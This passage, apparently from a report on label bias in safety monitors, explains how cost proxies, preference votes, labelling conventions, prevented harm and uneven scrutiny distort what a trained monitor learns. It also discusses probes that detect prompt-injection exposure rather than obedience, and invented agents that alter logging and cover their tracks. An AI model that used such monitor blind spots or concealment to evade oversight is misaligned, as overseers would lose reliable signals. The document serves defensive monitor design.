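### When a convenient label is good enough

Cost was a reasonable label to try. Insurers already record it for every patient, it comes in a single unit, and nobody has to make a subjective judgment about how ill someone is. Sicker patients cost more on average, and the programme exists partly to save money. The Society of Actuaries used cost prediction to compare the ten most widely used algorithms, and non-profit hospitals and government agencies built similar tools. Health, by contrast, has many dimensions and no single accepted measure. In *Mitigating Racial And Ethnic Bias And Advancing Health Equity In Clinical Algorithms*, a review of 109 articles, Cary, Zink and colleagues (2023) accept that developers often can't measure the need for care and have to use a substitute.

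These advantages are real, but they do not settle whether the substitute will rank people correctly. Put the label and the goal on the same scale, and call the difference between them the gap. The best possible prediction of the label from a set of inputs x is then

E[label | x] = E[goal | x] + E[gap | x]

If the average gap between label and goal is the same for every x, it adds a constant to every score and leaves the ranking correct. If the gap varies with x, an accurate model learns it along with the goal. Leaving race out of the inputs didn't prevent this in the cost case, probably because past spending and procedures also reflect how easily someone gets care. A high overall correlation between label and goal doesn't prevent it either, because cost can follow need closely across the whole population and still understate it for one group.

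Using a convenient label is therefore defensible when designers have good evidence that the gap between the label and the goal doesn't depend on anything the model can detect, or that it is too small to affect decisions. It is also defensible when the label is the goal. An insurer planning next year's budget wants to know what patients will cost, including the effects of unequal access, and the algorithm was well calibrated for that purpose.

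Before training a model, designers can look for problems with the Oracle Test, which Guerdan and colleagues take from earlier research on child welfare screening. Designers ask what concerns would remain if the model predicted its label perfectly. A hospital that asked this about cost would have had to consider patients who need care but don't receive it. The test can only reveal problems that someone thinks of, so it can't replace a comparison with data.

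One such comparison is to train a model on one label and test it on others that experts consider relevant. The experiment with three labels did this, and it showed that overall results can hide a problem. The cost model did reasonably well on avoidable costs and chronic conditions overall, so a hospital that looked only at those results might have approved it. The problem became clear when the researchers compared groups. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, argue that this type of bias is harder to detect than others.

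The comparison also needs a measure that does not share the label's faults. *RISED* (2026), a framework for evaluating medical decision tools before hospitals use them, sets three conditions for a measure of need. It must not be calculated from the training label or the features behind it, a clinician must be able to defend it as a measure of need rather than of how much care people use, and it must come from outside the data pipeline that feeds the model. If no available measure qualifies, the framework treats the result as informational, not as a pass or a fail. For a safety monitor, a suitable measure might be the judgments of investigators who thoroughly examine a small sample of runs without seeing the original verdicts.

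### The Algorithmic Bias Playbook

Obermeyer, Mullainathan and four co-authors turned this experience into a procedure, the *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (2021). They wrote it for health care, but they say in Chicago Booth's *Holding Algorithmic Bias at Bay* that they have also used its lessons in financial technology and criminal justice. The steps below follow the summary in the American Hospital Association's *4 Steps to Mitigate Algorithmic Bias* and use the care algorithm as the example.

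1. **Make an inventory.** List every algorithm the organisation uses or is developing, and appoint a senior person to maintain the list with a committee drawn from inside and outside the organisation. A hospital would list the care algorithm even though it bought the software from someone else.
2. **Screen each algorithm for bias.** Write down the ideal target and the actual target, then examine the inputs and outputs. For the care algorithm, the ideal target is the need for extra care and the actual target is next year's cost. For a safety monitor, they are the true outcome and the available label.
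3. **Retrain or suspend biased algorithms.** The options include training on more data and predicting a slightly different outcome. The manufacturer's experiment took the second option.
4. **Prevent new problems.** Set up a permanent team, give people a way to report concerns, and require documentation for each algorithm.

The second step should come before any modelling, because it only requires writing a sentence for each target. Its result should also guide the third step. More data can help if the training set contained too few patients of some kind, but it would not have helped the care algorithm, which already predicted cost accurately from the data it had.

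Documentation makes the screening easier for later users of the data. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, a set of consensus recommendations, asks dataset creators to record who chose the labels and how they produced them, and to flag labels at high risk of bias, including substitutes such as cost used in place of need.

Hospitals have far more advice of this kind than evidence about how well it works. Cary and colleagues searched research published between 2011 and 2022 and found 45 applications and tools for reducing bias. Only one article described a correction applied in clinical practice, and none of the studies followed patients forward from the change. In March 2026, Southwick reported in *AI healthcare tools with bias need to be pulled* that a hospital system's director of AI was still urging health systems to audit their algorithms and withdraw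 the biased ones.

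## What the labels used for AI safety record

In the health-care case, the label was a sum of money, so anyone who asked what the algorithm predicted could see that it wasn't health. Labels for AI safety usually have names that sound like the true outcome, such as "unsafe", "preferred" or "failed". To find out what such a label measures, designers have to look at the question the raters answered, the rule for combining their answers, and the cases included in the dataset.

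### Preference votes

A preference vote records which of two answers a person thought was better. Developers use these votes both to rank language models and to train them. A common way to turn votes into a ranking is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each language model a strength s and assumes that

P(A's answer preferred to B's) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

Each model gets only one number, so safety, clarity and length all feed into it if they influence the votes.

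*Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) examines how closely such votes follow safety when the voters are medical professionals. More than 736 clinicians cast 26,804 votes comparing answers from 13 language models, without knowing which model wrote which. They also scored answers from −2 to +2 on several criteria, with negative scores for answers that could mislead or endanger a patient. For 5,168 votes, the researchers had enough ratings to compare the vote with the same clinician's scores for both answers. The table gives the results.

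| Criterion | Preferred answer scored higher | Both scored the same | Preferred answer scored lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% |
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% |
| Handling of uncertainty | 54.7% | 41.3% | 4.0% |
| Clinical reasoning | 58.5% | 39.1% | 2.4% |

The paper emphasises that the preferred answer was no more harmless than the other in 46% of votes, and no more accurate in 39%, though in most of these cases the two answers scored the same. When the harmlessness scores differed, clinicians chose the more harmless answer 93% of the time. The ties are still a problem when the votes are used as safety labels, because a clinician who finds two answers equally harmless has to choose on some other ground, and that vote looks the same as one based on harm.

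To look for those other grounds, the researchers predicted the votes from different groups of features. They measured the fit with a pseudo-R², which is 0 if the features don't help and 1 if they predict every vote. The accuracy and harmlessness scores reached 0.551, surface features (length, clarity and completeness) reached 0.588, and all the features together reached 0.731. The rise from 0.551 to 0.731 is evidence that the votes reflect more than the safety scores. The small lead for surface features is weaker evidence, partly because completeness is itself a safety matter when an answer leaves out a warning. The two groups also overlap heavily, since their separate figures add up to more than 1.

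Length is the most worrying of the surface features. Preferred answers tended to be longer, but 50% of long answers failed on harmlessness, compared with 23% of short ones. Length itself may not cause the failures, since harder questions may produce both longer answers and more failures. But a monitor trained on these votes would probably still treat length as a sign of safety.

The study also ranks whole models, but this evidence is weaker because the models faced different mixes of tasks. The most preferred model, GPT-OSS 120B, failed on harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings, while Llama 3.3 70B, which ranked second to last, failed in 6.8%. However, medical specialties chose models that suited their own work, and only models that accept images had to read heart tracings, where 89.9% of answers failed on harmlessness or accuracy. The comparison of votes with scores avoids this problem because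 both answers in a pair respond to the same question.

### Factual questions and verdicts

*Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) found that people respond differently when asked whether something happened than when asked whether it broke a rule against that thing, though the answers should match. For example, raters asked "Did the agent change its logging settings?" might answer differently from raters asked "Did the agent break the rule against changing its logging settings?"

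The researchers wrote four rules: a dress code, a school meal policy, an apartment building's policy on dogs, and guidelines for online comments. Each rule prohibited three features. The dog policy, for example, excluded dogs that were large, badly groomed or aggressive-looking. For each rule, the researchers collected 2,000 photos or comments and had 20 people say which features each one contained, without telling them about the rule. Another 20 people read the rule and said whether each photo or comment broke it. The researchers then converted the first group's factual answers into verdicts, counting a violation whenever someone had marked at least one prohibited feature.

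The factual raters reported more violations under all four rules. The average excess was less than 8 percentage points for clothes and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. Zewe's MIT News article, *Study*, gives the range as 8 to 20 points, using the absolute difference between the two sets of labels. The two groups disagreed most about borderline cases. Among meals that divided the factual raters, 63% received significantly different labels from the two groups, compared with 38% of all meals.

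Some of the excess could come from how the researchers combined the answers. If someone wrongly marks each of three features 5% of the time, and the mistakes are independent, about 14% of harmless items are counted as violations. A monitor that flags an item when the answer to any of several factual questions is "yes" has the same weakness. But this can't explain the whole gap, because people who had read the rule also reported 11 of the 12 features less often when they gave reasons for their verdicts.

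The researchers tested other explanations for the gap, but it remained when they told the factual raters what the features were for, such as judging whether clothes suited an office or school. It also didn't seem to depend on whether people gave their verdict before or after their reasons, or on whether the question asked about violation or compliance. The researchers suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a wrong verdict could harm someone, but they did not test this.

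The difference carried over to trained models. Balagopalan and colleagues trained image and text classifiers on each kind of label and tested them against human verdicts. Under all four rules, the classifiers trained on factual labels were less accurate and wrongly reported more violations. The average loss of accuracy was about the same as from adding 20% to 40% random label noise or discarding 50% to 95% of the data. Unlike random noise, though, the errors in the factual labels are mostly in one direction.

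The size of the gap may not carry over to AI safety. The raters were crowd workers applying everyday rules, and the researchers selected items in which at least one prohibited feature was arguably present. Ordinary data would contain more clear-cut cases and probably show a smaller gap. The experiment also didn't test language models, which now supply many safety labels.

The experiment treats human verdicts as the correct answers because its goal is to reproduce human judgment. A monitor's designers may have a different goal. If their written rule is that every run that touches data without permission must raise a flag, a rater who excuses a minor case breaks that rule, and a factual label is closer to what they want. If a flag should mean that a human reviewer would find a violation, they need verdicts. Either label can work, but a team that trains a monitor on one and reads its scores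 as if it were trained on the other will misjudge what a flag means.

### Raters' private policies

Raters who answer the same question may still disagree about what makes something unsafe. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* introduces Annotator Policy Models, which infer each rater's criteria from the rater's own labels. This avoids asking raters to explain every decision, which costs more and may not reveal their real reasons.

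The method starts with a list of safety-related concepts. For one dataset, the researchers used a language model to compile 483 concepts, such as ammunition, and used software to mark which ones appeared in each text. They then fitted a small, readable model to each rater's labels. One version is a logistic regression, like the three-signal monitor, with a weight for every concept. Another is a set of rules that labels a text unsafe if certain concepts appear together.

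To check the method, the researchers instructed one simulated rater to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe, and the fitted models recovered the difference. They also applied the method to five language models acting as raters. On a dataset about drugs and weapons, the logistic regressions predicted 73% to 82% of the verdicts correctly, so they give only a rough picture of how each rater reached its verdicts.

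The researchers then applied the method to 123 people's ratings of the same 350 chatbot conversations. They found the misunderstandings and the disagreement about deflection described earlier by comparing the rules that fitted each person with the rules that fitted a set of expert labels. Some raters also considered it unsafe for the chatbot to ask follow-up questions about a harmful topic. The experts labeled such questions safe, but the instructions did not say how to treat them.

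The researchers fitted models to the majority vote within demographic groups to look for differences in values. In one conversation, a user argued that the Earth was flat and surrounded by a wall of ice, and the chatbot replied kindly before changing the subject. Millennial raters called this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it.

Clearer wording can fix a misunderstanding or a vague policy, but if people disagree because they have different values, designers have to decide whose judgments the label should represent. As the paper acknowledges, the fitted rules show what people disagree about but not why, so designers would need to ask them. For example, someone who objects to a change of subject might have read the policy differently or might have a different idea of harm.

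Combining votes can erase these differences before training starts. Suppose 40% of raters consider any logging change dangerous, the other 60% ignore logging, and everyone rates every run. The majority verdict won't depend on logging, so a monitor trained on it can't learn that anyone objected to the logging changes. Storing the share of raters who called each run dangerous would preserve that information. In the chatbot study, there were rules for most demographic groups that picked out conversations the group considered unsafe but the overall majority considered safe.

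The logistic version of the method also cannot detect sign contradictions, because it does not allow negative weights. The researchers assume that no concept makes a text safer. If a rater treats logging changes as reassuring, the best available weight is zero, so the rater will appear indifferent to them. Designers who suspect this can fit the weights without the restriction, or compare how often the rater flags similar runs with and without a logging change.

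### Labelling conventions

Sometimes a question has no true answer for a particular case, so the label follows a convention. This happens with monitors that try to identify the step where an agent's run went wrong. Naagarajan and Streif (2026) studied such labels in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, using τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle customer requests for an airline or a shop.

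Success on the benchmark depends on the final state of a database, so the researchers could find decisive steps by replaying runs. They first applied the correct actions to a fresh database to get the correct final state. They then went through each failed run and checked, after every change the agent made, whether the correct actions could still produce that state. The first change that made it impossible was the decisive step.

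Most failed runs contain no such step. The agent stops while the task is still achievable, often by transferring the customer to a human. By convention, the label in these cases marks the point where the agent gave up, which is necessarily at or near the end of the run.

As a result, a rule that always names the last step can do very well without reading the run. On three sets of runs in which most failures were of this kind, the rule was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time, better than every other method tested, including a GPT-4o judge that read the whole run. On two sets from other agents, it was right only 15% and 41% of the time.

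Replay confirmed a decisive step in only 66 of the 596 failures in a separate, larger collection. It did so for 36% of the airline failures and 2% of the shop failures. The researchers also took 38 failures with a confirmed decisive step and tested rules that used only position. The best rule was right 44% of the time, compared with 43% for random guessing. The sample is small, but the result supports their explanation that the earlier success came from the labelling convention.

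The convention also made the judges look worse than they were. Naagarajan and Streif told another judge, Mistral-Small-24B, that when an agent gives up, the decisive step is the one where it gives up. The judge's accuracy rose from 41% to 85% on one set and from 5% to 31% on another. Without that instruction, it tended to choose an earlier step, which a developer trying to fix the agent might well find more useful.

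Even labels made by replaying runs depend on how the labelled event is defined. Among a coding agent's failed runs, 7.6% had a point of no return when that meant the repaired code would no longer pass its tests, and 52.4% did when it meant the reference fix could no longer be applied to the agent's files.

To correct for position, the researchers subtract the accuracy of the best rule that ignores content:

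lift = accuracy of the method − accuracy of the best position rule

One of their methods, which reads the agent's internal activity, was right 53% of the time. Always naming the last step was right 88% of the time on the same set, so the method's lift was −35 percentage points. A negative lift means that a method's accuracy is no evidence of skill, though the method may still have learned something. On a different benchmark, the best published system had a positive lift. It was right 52% of the time, compared with 16% for always naming the first step.

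Labels that record only whether a run failed need a similar comparison, because the number of steps alone predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.716. The link between length and failure can also reverse. Failed airline runs tended to have longer transcripts than successful ones, while failed shop runs had slightly shorter ones. A monitor that used only length and learned from the airline runs that longer transcripts signal failure would therefore do slightly worse than chance on the shop runs.

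### Meeting an attack and acting on it

A monitor trained on runs that are all labeled correctly can still detect the wrong thing if the dangerous runs share some other feature that many of the safe ones lack. *Exposure Is Not Commitment* (Sinha, 2026) demonstrated this with prompt injection, the attack by hidden instructions described earlier. An agent can encounter such an attack (exposure) without obeying it (commitment).

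The main experiment used the language model Qwen2.5-7B in 280 office tasks. In 141, the model encountered an attack and chose a tool the attacker wanted it to use. In 99, it encountered an attack but did not choose such a tool, and the other 40 had no attack. Sinha trained a probe on the model's activations to separate the 141 unsafe runs from the rest, as a developer might do with ordinary incident labels.

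The probe flagged all 141 unsafe runs before the unsafe action took place. It also flagged all 99 runs in which the model encountered an attack but did nothing wrong, and 18 of the 40 clean runs. Among the safe runs, its scores separated attacked runs from clean ones perfectly (AUROC 1.000), but its early scores predicted much less accurately which attacked runs would become unsafe (AUROC 0.672).

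The usual test can easily miss this. Suppose a monitor detects attacks perfectly but knows nothing about whether the agent will obey. If c is the share of safe runs that contain no attack, the monitor ranks an unsafe run above a safe one with probability

AUROC = c + (1 − c)/2 = (1 + c)/2

A monitor that detects attacks but can't tell whether the agent complied ranks an unsafe run above every clean run and, on average, above half of the safe runs that contain an attack. In Sinha's experiment, 40 of the 139 safe runs were clean, which gives an AUROC of 0.64. If 90% of the safe runs were clean, which is plausible for a test built from everyday traffic, the same monitor would score 0.95, but it would still raise an alarm every time an agent correctly ignored an attack.

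Training only on attacked runs fixed this, because the presence of an attack could no longer help distinguish the two classes. With this change, the original type of probe improved from an AUROC of 0.672 to 0.763 at predicting unsafe actions, and a stronger type reached 0.853. A classifier that read the visible text scored 0.855, so access to the model's activations gave no advantage for this task.

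Sinha repeated the experiment on two other models. The table shows what probes of the original type learned when trained on a mix of attacked and clean runs.

| Model | Ranks attacked above clean, among safe runs | Ranks unsafe above safe, among attacked runs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.000 | 0.672 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.282 | 0.835 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.957 | 0.785 |

The same labelling procedure thus produced a probe that detected attacks in Qwen, but one that detected both attacks and obedience in OLMo-2. Training only on attacked runs hardly helped the original type of probe on OLMo-2, where it scored 0.792, so mixed data doesn't always cause the problem.

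On Mistral, the probe predicted obedience well but usually scored a clean run as more dangerous than one in which the model resisted an attack. This ranking would be an order contradiction if the designers had written that encountering an attack makes a run more worrying. Nothing in the labels supported the ranking, since every unsafe run contained an attack. A likely cause is that the probe compares each run with the average unsafe run and the average safe run. Of Mistral's 353 safe runs, 313 contained an attack, so neither average closely resembled a clean run.

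All three models are small, the tasks come from one benchmark, and the attackers did not try to evade the monitor. Sinha did not measure how often the retrained probes raise false alarms on clean runs. An attack detector can still be useful, for example to decide which runs deserve closer monitoring, but it should not block an agent on the grounds that the agent is about to do harm.

### Checking a label set before training

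Designers can spot most of these problems before training by checking the labels and the records of how people produced them.

1. Find the exact question that raters answered, including any rule they saw. Decide whether it asked for a preference, a fact or a verdict, and compare that with what a flag from the monitor should mean. Balagopalan and colleagues recommend that anyone who supplies a dataset disclose this wording.
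2. If the labels are preference votes, have raters score harm separately on a sample. Count how often the preferred case is safer, equally safe and less safe.
3. Keep every rater's label as well as the combined one. Where raters disagree repeatedly, ask some of them why before changing the instructions or the policy.
4. Find out what labellers recorded when a case had no clear answer. Count those cases, and report results with and without them.
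5. Test simple rules that ignore content, such as "the longest run is the most dangerous" or "the last step is to blame". A monitor has to beat the best of them before its score counts as evidence of skill.
6. Make a table of the label against the circumstances of each run, such as whether the agent met an attack. If nearly all the dangerous runs share a circumstance, add safe runs that share it too, and measure performance on those runs separately.
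7. For every signal that the stated commitments call dangerous, compare how often otherwise similar runs with and without it have a "dangerous" label. If the signal appears to make runs safer, have someone investigate a sample of them thoroughly before using the labels.

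## How fitting produces a weight the designers would reject

Training can turn a warning sign into a reassuring one even when the code has no bugs and the raters are careful. Someone may prevent the harm, so the records show no incident. The labels may depend on how closely people were looking. Or common mild harms may so outnumber rare severe ones that the mild ones determine the weight. In each case the fitting procedure finds the weights that best match the labels, so a better procedure won't help.

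### Harm that someone prevented

The best-known example comes from pneumonia research in the 1990s. Because hospital treatment was expensive, researchers in Pittsburgh wanted to predict which patients had a low risk of dying, so that doctors could treat them at home.

*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight kinds of model, including logistic regression, a neural network, a set of if-then rules and a method that looks up the most similar past patients. The researchers used the records of 14,199 adult pneumonia patients at 78 hospitals, about 11% of whom died. Each record held 46 facts about the patient on admission, such as age, breathing rate and whether the patient had asthma. The researchers fitted the models to 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

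The researchers selected the patients each model rated most likely to survive and counted how many had died. When they selected about 30% of patients, fewer than 1.5% of those selected had died, for every model. When they selected between 10% and 60%, the error rates of all eight models stayed within one percentage point of each other. On this evidence, a hospital could have used any of the models.

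But people could read only some of the models. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recounts that the rule-learning system learned that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. Asthma makes pneumonia much more dangerous if the patient stays at home. The pattern in the records was real because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied patients with asthma the care that had lowered their death rate.

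The neural networks were the most accurate models, and the team assumed that they had learned the asthma pattern too. The team knew several ways to remove it, such as retraining without asthmatic patients, but nobody could read the networks to find other patterns of the same kind. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also get prompt treatment, and a network might then predict lower risk for them. The team decided to go ahead only with models that people could read, such as logistic regression. The logistic regression had also given asthma a negative weight, but anyone could see that weight and change it.

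How much accuracy the team gave up is less clear than the usual figures suggest. Caruana and colleagues report that the neural network had an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression, but led by only about 0.02 on the 14,199 patients. The larger gap matches results in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005), which used a different set of 2,287 patients and predicted severe complications and some intensive care admissions as well as deaths. In that study, the neural network scored 0.863 and logistic regression 0.774. But logistic regression had scored 0.828 with 1,200 training patients, and fell to 0.774 only when the researchers used all 1,601. They suggest that the way they selected its variables might explain the drop. If so, much of the gap was not caused by using a readable model.

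The asthma story comes from the 2015 account and does not appear in the 1997 paper. Caruana and colleagues give no figures for how many asthmatic patients went to intensive care, but they found the same pattern when they fitted new models to the 14,199 patients. Two of these were additive models, which give each signal its own curve instead of a single weight and add up the results.

| Model | AUROC |
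|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 |
| Random forest (many decision trees that vote) | 0.8460 |
| LogitBoost (another combination of simple models) | 0.8493 |
| Additive model | 0.8542 |
| Additive model with ten pairs of signals | 0.8576 |

The most accurate model in the table was one that people could read, and it too treated asthma as lowering the risk of death. It did the same for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which the original team had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also got earlier or more aggressive care, but they recommend investigating before anyone edits the model. The model also predicted a lower risk for patients with no recorded result for a blood test called BUN, probably because doctors tend not to order the test for people who look healthy.

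Differences in care can also make a signal look more dangerous than it is. Predicted risk jumped at about age 86, and the paper suggests that doctors may treat patients over 85 differently, raising their risk. The estimates for the very old are uncertain, so the jump could be an artefact.

Whether the negative weight on asthma is a mistake depends on the question. The records contain information about one probability, and the hospital needed another:

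P(death | asthma, usual care)

P(death | asthma, treated at home)

AAAS's conference abstract *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* explains that asthmatic patients have a lower risk only if doctors treat them quickly and aggressively. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) therefore considers the original model correct for actuarial use but says it needs repair before it guides treatment. The 1997 team had seen that the risks of death in hospital and at home might differ, and wrote down their assumption that a patient with a very low risk in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. That assumption fails for asthma.

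### The same effect in an agent monitor

The same thing could happen to the monitor with three signals. Suppose a company runs an agent 1,000 times, and the agent changes its logging settings in 200 of those runs. Without intervention, 40 of these 200 runs (20%) would cause harm. Reviewers distrust logging changes, so they watch these runs closely and stop 36 of the 40 harmful ones in time. The incident log records the other 4. Nobody watches the remaining 800 runs, and 40 of them cause harm.

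| | Runs | Harmful if nobody intervenes | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging changed | 200 | 40 (20%) | 4 (2%) |
| Logging unchanged | 800 | 40 (5%) | 40 (5%) |

When logging is the only signal in a logistic regression, its fitted weight is the logarithm of the ratio between the two groups' odds. The recorded odds are 4/196 = 0.0204 with a logging change and 40/760 = 0.0526 without one, so

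w = ln(0.0204 / 0.0526) = −0.95

Without intervention the odds for the first group would be 40/160 = 0.25, and the weight would be

w = ln(0.25 / 0.0526) = +1.56

A logging change multiplies the odds of harm by almost 5, yet the fitted monitor lowers its estimate of those odds by more than half when it sees one. This sign contradiction arises because the reviewers stop most of the harmful runs. If they stopped only half, the weight would be +0.75, which is too small but has the right sign. At 75%, the weight would be zero and the signal would look irrelevant. Above 75%, the weight is negative, and it falls further as the reviewers stop a larger share.

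The score becomes dangerous when the company acts on it. If managers see that runs with logging changes have the lowest scores and move the reviewers elsewhere, the 36 harmful runs that reviewers used to stop would go ahead. Incidents would rise from 44 to 80 unless the reviewers stopped other harmful runs instead.

Designers can't tell from the incident log alone that the weight is wrong. The log might also show 4 incidents in 200 runs if logging changes were mostly routine maintenance and nobody had intervened, and the negative weight would then be accurate. To distinguish the two cases, designers need a record of what the reviewers did. Before trusting a weight with a surprising sign, they therefore need to know who could have acted on the signal before the label was recorded.

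### Labels that depend on how closely people look

An incident gets into a log only if someone notices it, so the label partly measures how closely people were looking. Suppose agents in two departments each cause harm in 5% of their runs. Department A has a security reviewer who notices 80% of the harmful runs. Department B has no reviewer, and its staff notice 20%. The log then marks 4% of A's runs as incidents and 1% of B's. A monitor that uses the department as a signal will give A a weight of 1.42, which multiplies the estimated odds of danger by about 4, although the correct weight is zero.

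Giving the monitor each agent's past record makes this worse. An agent with four logged incidents has probably caused about 5 harmful runs if it works in A and about 20 if it works in B. If the two agents have done the same number of runs, the one in B is more worrying. But A's reviewer will also notice more of whatever the agent in A does next, so a monitor trained on the log will still score that agent at least as high, which is an order contradiction.

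Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, study this problem in criminal justice. Developers train courts' risk scores on rearrest, which depends partly on policing. As evidence, the paper cites a study that measured driving speeds with mobile phone data and found that police issued speeding tickets at different rates in different neighbourhoods, even after the researchers adjusted for speeding.

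Zanger-Tishler and colleagues start with a simplified model in which every quantity has an average of 0 and a variance of 1:

past arrests = 0.4 × policing + 0.4 × past offending + chance

future arrests = 0.4 × policing + 0.4 × future offending + chance

Past and future offending are correlated because people who offend a lot tend to keep offending. The parameter β measures how strongly the neighbourhood affects offending itself. A developer wants to predict offending but has only arrests as labels, and must decide whether to include the level of policing as a signal.

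Setting β to 0, so that policing is unrelated to offending, gives two very different formulas. The best prediction of future arrests is

0.08 × past arrests + 0.37 × policing

while the best prediction of future offending is

0.19 × past arrests − 0.08 × policing

The weight on policing is negative, even though policing has no connection to offending here, because the formula also contains past arrests. If two people have the same arrest record, the one in the more heavily policed area probably committed fewer offences, and is therefore less likely to offend in future. Statisticians call the arrest record a collider, a variable with two separate causes, which here are offending and policing. Among people with the same value of a collider, more of one cause implies less of the other.

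The table gives the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) of models trained on arrests, again with β at 0.

| Prediction based on | Error on future arrests | Error on future offending |
|---|---|---|
| Past arrests and policing | 0.91 | 1.07 |
| Past arrests only | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Nothing (same prediction for everyone) | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Adding the policing signal improves predictions of arrests but makes predictions of offending worse than no prediction at all. A developer who could see only the first column would choose the wrong model.

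### When dropping a signal helps

The paper's main theorem covers this situation in general. Let Y be the true outcome, Y′ the label, X the signals that the developer will certainly use, and Z the signal in question. The simple predictor is Ŷ_X = E[Y′ | X], and the complex one is Ŷ_XZ = E[Y′ | X, Z]. The theorem gives the difference between their squared errors on the true outcome:

E[(Ŷ_XZ − Y)²] − E[(Ŷ_X − Y)²] = (E[Var(Y′ | X)] − E[Var(Y′ | X, Z)]) − 2 E[Cov(Ŷ_XZ, Y | X)]

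The term in large brackets is how much Z improves the prediction of the label, and it is never negative. The last term measures whether the complex predictor moves in the same direction as the true outcome among cases with the same X. If they move in opposite directions on average, both terms count against the complex predictor, so the simple one performs better.

For predictors in which Z has a single weight, a corollary turns this into a rule about signs. If, among cases with the same X, Z correlates positively with the label and negatively with the true outcome, then dropping Z improves the prediction of the true outcome. The same holds if the signs are reversed, or if Z is uncorrelated with the true outcome once X is known.

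A signal can worsen predictions of the true outcome even when its fitted weight has the right sign. For a weighted sum, the equation implies that dropping Z helps whenever the weight that would best predict the true outcome is less than half the fitted weight. In the arrest model, the two weights have opposite signs only when β is below about 0.09, but dropping the policing signal helps whenever β is below about 0.38.

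The rule also applies to the logging example, where the fitted weight was −0.95 and the correct one +1.56. The monitor's probabilities differ from the true rates of harm by a root-mean-square error of 8.0 percentage points with the signal and 7.0 without it. Dropping the signal therefore makes the probabilities more accurate, but the monitor then gives every run the same 4.4%, which is useless for choosing which runs to review.

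Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested the idea on two sets of data. The first covered 25,918 felony arrests in a large American county between 2013 and 2019. One model predicted rearrest from age and number of past arrests, and the other also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district. Nobody knows who actually reoffended, so the researchers simulated reoffending under a range of assumptions. The model without location predicted the simulated offences better when people from heavily policed districts were assumed to be less likely to reoffend than others of the same age and record. The model with location did better when they were assumed to be sufficiently more likely to reoffend. This doesn't settle what a real court should do, because the result depends on a relationship the researchers had to assume.

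The second test, which needed no simulated outcome, used a synthetic, privacy-protecting version of the data from Obermeyer and colleagues' study of the health-care algorithm. Both models predicted future medical costs. The complex one used 150 predictors, and the simple one used 128, leaving out past costs and demographic details. The researchers then checked which patients had at least three chronic diseases in the following year. However many places the care programme had, the simple model found more of these high-need patients and enrolled more Black patients. Both models were trained on the wrong label, and dropping 22 predictors partly made up for this. The researchers removed all 22 together, so the comparison doesn't show which ones made the complex model worse.

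Choosing which features to drop is the hard part. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) calls the result an important theoretical insight but objects that it offers no constructive method for selecting features. Applying the corollary requires knowing the sign of a correlation with the true outcome, which the developer has not measured. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest measuring the true outcome for a small sample, which may be too small to train a model but large enough to compare models with and without a signal. If that is impossible, they suggest simulating the outcome under several plausible assumptions, as they did with the arrests.

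*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) varied the label bias in several datasets and measured how unfair the resulting models were. Biased labels increased unfairness most when the other features made it easy to infer a person's group, and removing features correlated with group membership could reduce the effect. In two datasets where group membership was hard to infer, even the maximum label bias made no significant difference. For the two departments, then, deleting the department from the inputs may achieve little if the monitor can infer it from the tools an agent uses.

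Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also prove a converse in their 2023 preprint. If the label equals the true outcome plus noise that is independent of all the signals, adding a signal can't make the best prediction of the true outcome worse, and in practice will usually improve it. So none of this is a general argument for using fewer signals.

In diabetes screening, race and ethnicity are a signal worth keeping. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) estimated diabetes risk for 18,000 people in an American health survey. A model that ignored race and ethnicity underestimated the risk for Asian, Black and Hispanic patients and overestimated it for White patients. If doctors used this model to screen everyone whose estimated risk was above 1.5%, they would miss nearly 14% of Asian patients who could expect to benefit, and would screen about 9% of White patients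 who could expect more harm than benefit. The survey includes laboratory data, so its diabetes label probably depends less on access to a doctor than a label based on medical costs does. The same kind of feature can therefore help or do harm, depending on how people produced the label.

### Common mild harms and rare severe ones

A monitor can also learn a wrong weight when every label is correct. The training penalty has one term per run, and a run that wasted an hour of computing time counts as much as one that stole customer records. If both are labeled "dangerous", the more common kind of harm largely determines the weights.

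In another invented example, 9,000 of 10,000 runs are harmless, 980 cause mild harm and 20 cause severe harm. The mild harms mostly come from short runs in which the agent is careless but never touches the logging settings. In the severe ones, the agent usually covers its tracks.

| | Runs | Logging changed | Logging unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 9,000 | 900 (10%) | 8,100 |
| Mild harm | 980 | 49 (5%) | 931 |
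| Severe harm | 20 | 16 (80%) | 4 |

For a yes-or-no signal, logistic regression chooses the weight so that the average predicted probability among runs with the signal equals the share of those runs labelled dangerous. Here 65 of the 965 runs with a logging change are dangerous (6.7%), compared with 935 of the 9,035 others (10.3%). The weight is

w = ln[(65/900) / (935/8,100)] = −0.47

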